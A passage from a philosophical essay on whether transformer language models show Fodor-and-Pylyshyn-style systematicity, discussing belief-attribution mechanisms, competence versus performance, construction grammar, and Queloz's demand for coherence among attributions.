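The natural reply is that people are like this too. Millière and Buckner describe human *content effects*. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable, and they do better at a well-known logic puzzle when it is about catching underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same effects in language models, which were also less confident on the problems that take people longest. We don't usually conclude from these effects that people can't reason.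 But these are studies of reasoning, so they support the reply about keeping track of believers only by analogy.

Millière and Buckner cite a finding that models can form a circuit for syllogisms that works regardless of subject matter, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the conclusion is false. If belief attribution worked this way, a model could have a fully general mechanism for it and still deny that a user holds the false belief he has just stated. That would fit Nguyen and Salim's finding that models answered much better when told not to check the facts, although nobody has shown that the same kind of override is responsible.

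This reply relies on separating competence from performance. The distinction is easy to abuse, because one can blame any failure on performance and still claim perfect competence. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept the distinction for people: someone might react differently to "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" because he once had a bad experience with a Bill. They deny that it excuses the failure of Lake and Baroni's network. They tested the version closest to a model of pure competence, and it still failed. Another version had learned partly from people's actual responses, including their mistakes. They object that reproducing human errors is imitation and is irrelevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

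Vegner and colleagues identify representational systematicity with competence and behavioural systematicity with performance. This gives the distinction between competence and performance some meaning in a network, where the same weights produce both right and wrong answers. A researcher who attributes an error to performance should be able to identify a mechanism that would handle every case and something separate that interferes with it. The blurred order signal is a fairly good candidate for the interference, because the blur largely disappears when the list is short. Interference of this kind would not explain a model's failure with one unusual name in even the shortest text.

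Removing an obstacle can also give too much help. Russin and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 16.7% on a difficult version of SCAN, a test that uses commands like "run twice and jump", and 99.7% when prompts led it through the problem step by step. Critics take such a jump as evidence that the ability is fragile. Russin and colleagues answer that people's performance also depends on their instructions. Both points are fair, and which applies depends on the prompt. A reminder to be careful reveals an ability the model already had, whereas a worked method for splitting up the problem may supply part of it.

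Vegner and colleagues describe the converse case, in which Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on tasks that recombined a few hidden variables. The variables could be decoded from its activations, but the model didn't use them on new combinations. It succeeded only after the researchers attached a second network that took the decoded variables as input. It would be strange to credit the original transformer with a competence for those combinations, since nothing in it could exercise that competence. A reasonable rule is that a network has a competence if some input brings it out without giving away the answer or the method.

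### A language of thought, or something else?

Suppose premise 3 holds and training produces pointers and variables. According to the second horn of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, a transformer that succeeds this way merely implements a symbol system, and we can learn nothing new about thought from it.

Russin and colleagues think this confuses what could be true with what must be true. A successful network could be running a symbol system, but this is guaranteed only if a symbol system is defined as anything that behaves systematically. Saying that the network has symbols would then redescribe its behaviour without explaining it. They also relay David Chalmers's objection that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasons for doubting networks appeal to features that all networks share, including networks that do run symbol systems, so the argument would prove that those can't be systematic either.

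Goodale and Mascarenhas are closer to this than the title of their paper suggests. They say there are excellent reasons to doubt that networks can at best implement symbols, and they agree that behaviour doesn't settle what is inside. So the only way forward is to compare the mechanism with what a classical symbol system would have:

| In a classical symbol system | In the transformers studied so far |
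|---|---|
| A symbol is the same wherever it occurs | Binding IDs partly transfer between tasks, but the subspaces differ between two sets of belief stories |
| Rules respond to form and ignore content | The lookbacks use order, but retrieval can also depend on the word itself |
| An address picks out exactly one place | The order signal picks out a rough region of a long list |
| One procedure handles every case | Wu and colleagues' network kept a shortcut alongside its general procedure |

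These transformers resemble symbol systems in some ways and not others, as Russin and colleagues expected. They call such cases *informative* implementations, because a network can realise part of an old theory while showing that the theory needs revising. Millière and Buckner likewise say that circuits rarely match a simple algorithm exactly, but that an approximate match is still useful if it predicts what the model does under new inputs and interventions. For example, the lookback account correctly predicted that the model would answer "beer", which was wrong in both stories.

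Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the blur is a hardware fault, like a computer's faulty memory chip. That reply seems fair for something that only causes errors. It is less convincing for the mixture of order, words and pointers, because the model uses that mixture to identify whose belief the question is about.

How much resemblance is enough also depends on what one means by a language of thought. Millière and Buckner set out a range of standards for inference. Nicholas Shea requires only that a computation follow the same procedure whatever its contents are. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also require inputs with sentence-like structure and a logical rule. Wu and colleagues' small network clearly meets Shea's standard, but Millière and Buckner leave open whether it meets the stricter one. A lookback only retrieves information and doesn't draw a logical inference, so the stricter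 standard would have to apply to whatever the model does next.

*Eliminativists*, at the other extreme, say that if networks succeed without built-in symbols, we should stop explaining human thought with symbols too. The binding results make this view harder to defend, because the account that best predicts the models' answers is stated in terms of pointers, even though no one built pointers into the models.

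Queloz offers a third option, which returns to Evans's view that thinking is using several abilities together and doesn't require mental symbols. The structure of a person's thoughts would then come from how she learned and practised those abilities. Fodor instead explained structured abilities by structured symbols. Queloz suggests that we acquire much of this structure from our culture, and that language may even have given our thinking structure it would otherwise lack.

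That is an attractive description of a language model, which learns from text that already has the structure. It also explains why it matters that the model uses the same lookback for Bob and Carla. It would be using one ability in both cases, whether or not anything in it should be called a symbol. The risk is inferring too much about the model from the structure of the text. In *Talking Our Way to Systematicity*, Salje (2019) advises against relying on the argument that our thought must recombine without limit because the language we express it in does. She tries three ways of getting from language to thought and finds it much harder than it looks. A model's ability to print every sentence in the grid is no better a reason to credit it with every corresponding thought.

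### Does training make systematicity a law?

Fodor and McLaughlin wanted systematicity to follow necessarily from how a mind is built. Robert Hadley replied that this requirement is too strong, since even symbol systems can have gaps in their systematicity. That leaves Goodale and Mascarenhas's weaker claim that symbol systems are systematic by default, whereas networks have so far needed strong design constraints to be systematic.

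Training might make a general way of binding the default for a network, just as simplicity makes the unrestricted rule the default for a symbol system. Texts constantly pair names with facts that have never occurred together before, so a model that had memorised a list of pairs would keep making bad predictions. Vegner and colleagues add that the data a systematic learner needs should grow in proportion to the number of concepts, while the data an unsystematic learner needs should grow exponentially. If so, binding with gaps would be possible but would take more data to learn, which would explain why punctate models are rare.

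This explanation works only as far as the training text varies, as Goodale and Mascarenhas showed with a network trained without "four times". Networks also seem to need more training than an ideal systematic learner would. Vegner and colleagues cite a study of image generators in which the training needed for a new concept grew exponentially with its distance from familiar ones, and another in which transformers needed disproportionately more data to combine algorithms.

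So training probably makes systematicity usual among transformers, and perhaps lawful among those trained on sufficiently varied text. A law with that condition isn't what Fodor and McLaughlin had in mind, but it does make predictions. Writers attribute the same kinds of belief to many different people, so binding should be most general when one person is swapped for another as the believer. It should be less reliable for believers who rarely appear with certain kinds of content, such as a baby with beliefs about interest rates.

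Russin and colleagues suspect that human systematicity is conditional in the same way. They suggest that people generalise well in the kinds of task that evolution or experience has prepared them for, and point to motor skills that people fail to extend beyond what they practised. Goodale and Mascarenhas, by contrast, would expect someone who had learned "three times" and "five times" to have no difficulty with "four times".

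Millière and Buckner trace the dispute to different aims, since one side wants the guaranteed competence of an ideal symbol system and the other wants a model of people, who are sometimes unsystematic. That is partly right, but the two sides also expect different results from the same experiment on people, which neither has run.

### Are strict rules the right standard?

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that researchers have been judging models by a standard that human language doesn't meet. They define a rule as a generalisation with variables that any item of the right type can fill, regardless of context, frequency or similarity. They think speakers instead know a vast network of *constructions*, learned patterns that have their own meanings and restrict what can fill their slots. For example, the slot in "ago" phrases is for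 a period of time, so we understand "three rest stops ago" by treating the rest stops as a measure of time.

Their examples challenge the idea that a word contributes the same meaning wherever it appears. "The girl loves mosquitoes" and "mosquitoes love the girl" have the same parts, but the girl's love is very different from the mosquitoes'. Similarly, "jump twice" means jumping two times, while "think twice" means hesitating.

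"Thinks" may be a case of this, since the word makes both people and models more likely to attribute a false belief. Under strict rules, that is a mistake about the character's mind, but Weissweiler and colleagues give us a way to see it as knowledge of how English speakers use the word. A fair test of belief attribution shouldn't penalise a model for learning that usage.

A model that could attribute a belief to Anna but not to Ben would still have a gap, because nothing about the construction "X thinks that" makes it behave differently for the two of them. Weissweiler and colleagues can accept this, because they allow that some constructions may be fully abstract and so work just like rules. The position for the believer comes close to being fully abstract, at least when the believers are people. The position for the content is less uniform, so anyone applying the strict standard there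 is more likely to mistake ordinary sensitivity to context for a failure to recombine.

### Coherence between attributions

Queloz thinks the whole debate has concentrated on the easier problem. He distinguishes *microsystematicity*, the inner structure of a single thought, from *macrosystematicity*, which is how well a body of thoughts fits together. Macrosystematicity includes being consistent, having thoughts that support one another, leaving no obvious gaps, and relying on a few general principles. He calls building networks that strive for this the *hard systematicity challenge*.

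Queloz thinks the original challenge has lost much of its force, partly because of Lake and Baroni's network. Goodale and Mascarenhas's results undercut that reason, but Queloz's own demand doesn't depend on it.

The demand goes back to Kant and his contemporaries. Suppose someone sees a stick that looks straight in the air and bent when half under water, and is completely indifferent to the conflict. She isn't treating the two appearances as appearances of one stick, so it is doubtful that she is perceiving a stick at all. Queloz concludes that a system must strive for coherence to have beliefs, but needn't be fully coherent, since that requirement would disqualify people. He counts a system as striving if it tends to produce consistent outputs and to correct inconsistencies when it detects them or somebody points them out, even if none of this is conscious.

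Recombination doesn't ensure that a system detects tension between its attributions. The system could form every attribution in the grid and still hold that Ben will look in the box, wants the ball, and believes the ball is in the basket. Bawatneh and colleagues found a similar failure in models that answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event she had missed. In de Haan and colleagues' shoe-box story, however, Claude changed its wrong answer when asked to explain it, which is the kind of correction Queloz has in mind.

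Belief attribution complicates the demand for coherence, because an attributor must also leave some conflicts alone. Suppose Anna believes a cup is blue, Ben believes it is green, and it is really red. The three colours are incompatible, but the attributions "Anna believes it is blue" and "Ben believes it is green" are consistent with each other and with the cup being red. An attributor who changed Anna's belief to match the cup would be seeking coherence where none is required. Models that deny that a user holds a false belief may be making this mistake. Queloz's standard therefore has to apply separately to each person's beliefs and to the attributor's own view of the world, which requires a system to keep track of who believes what.
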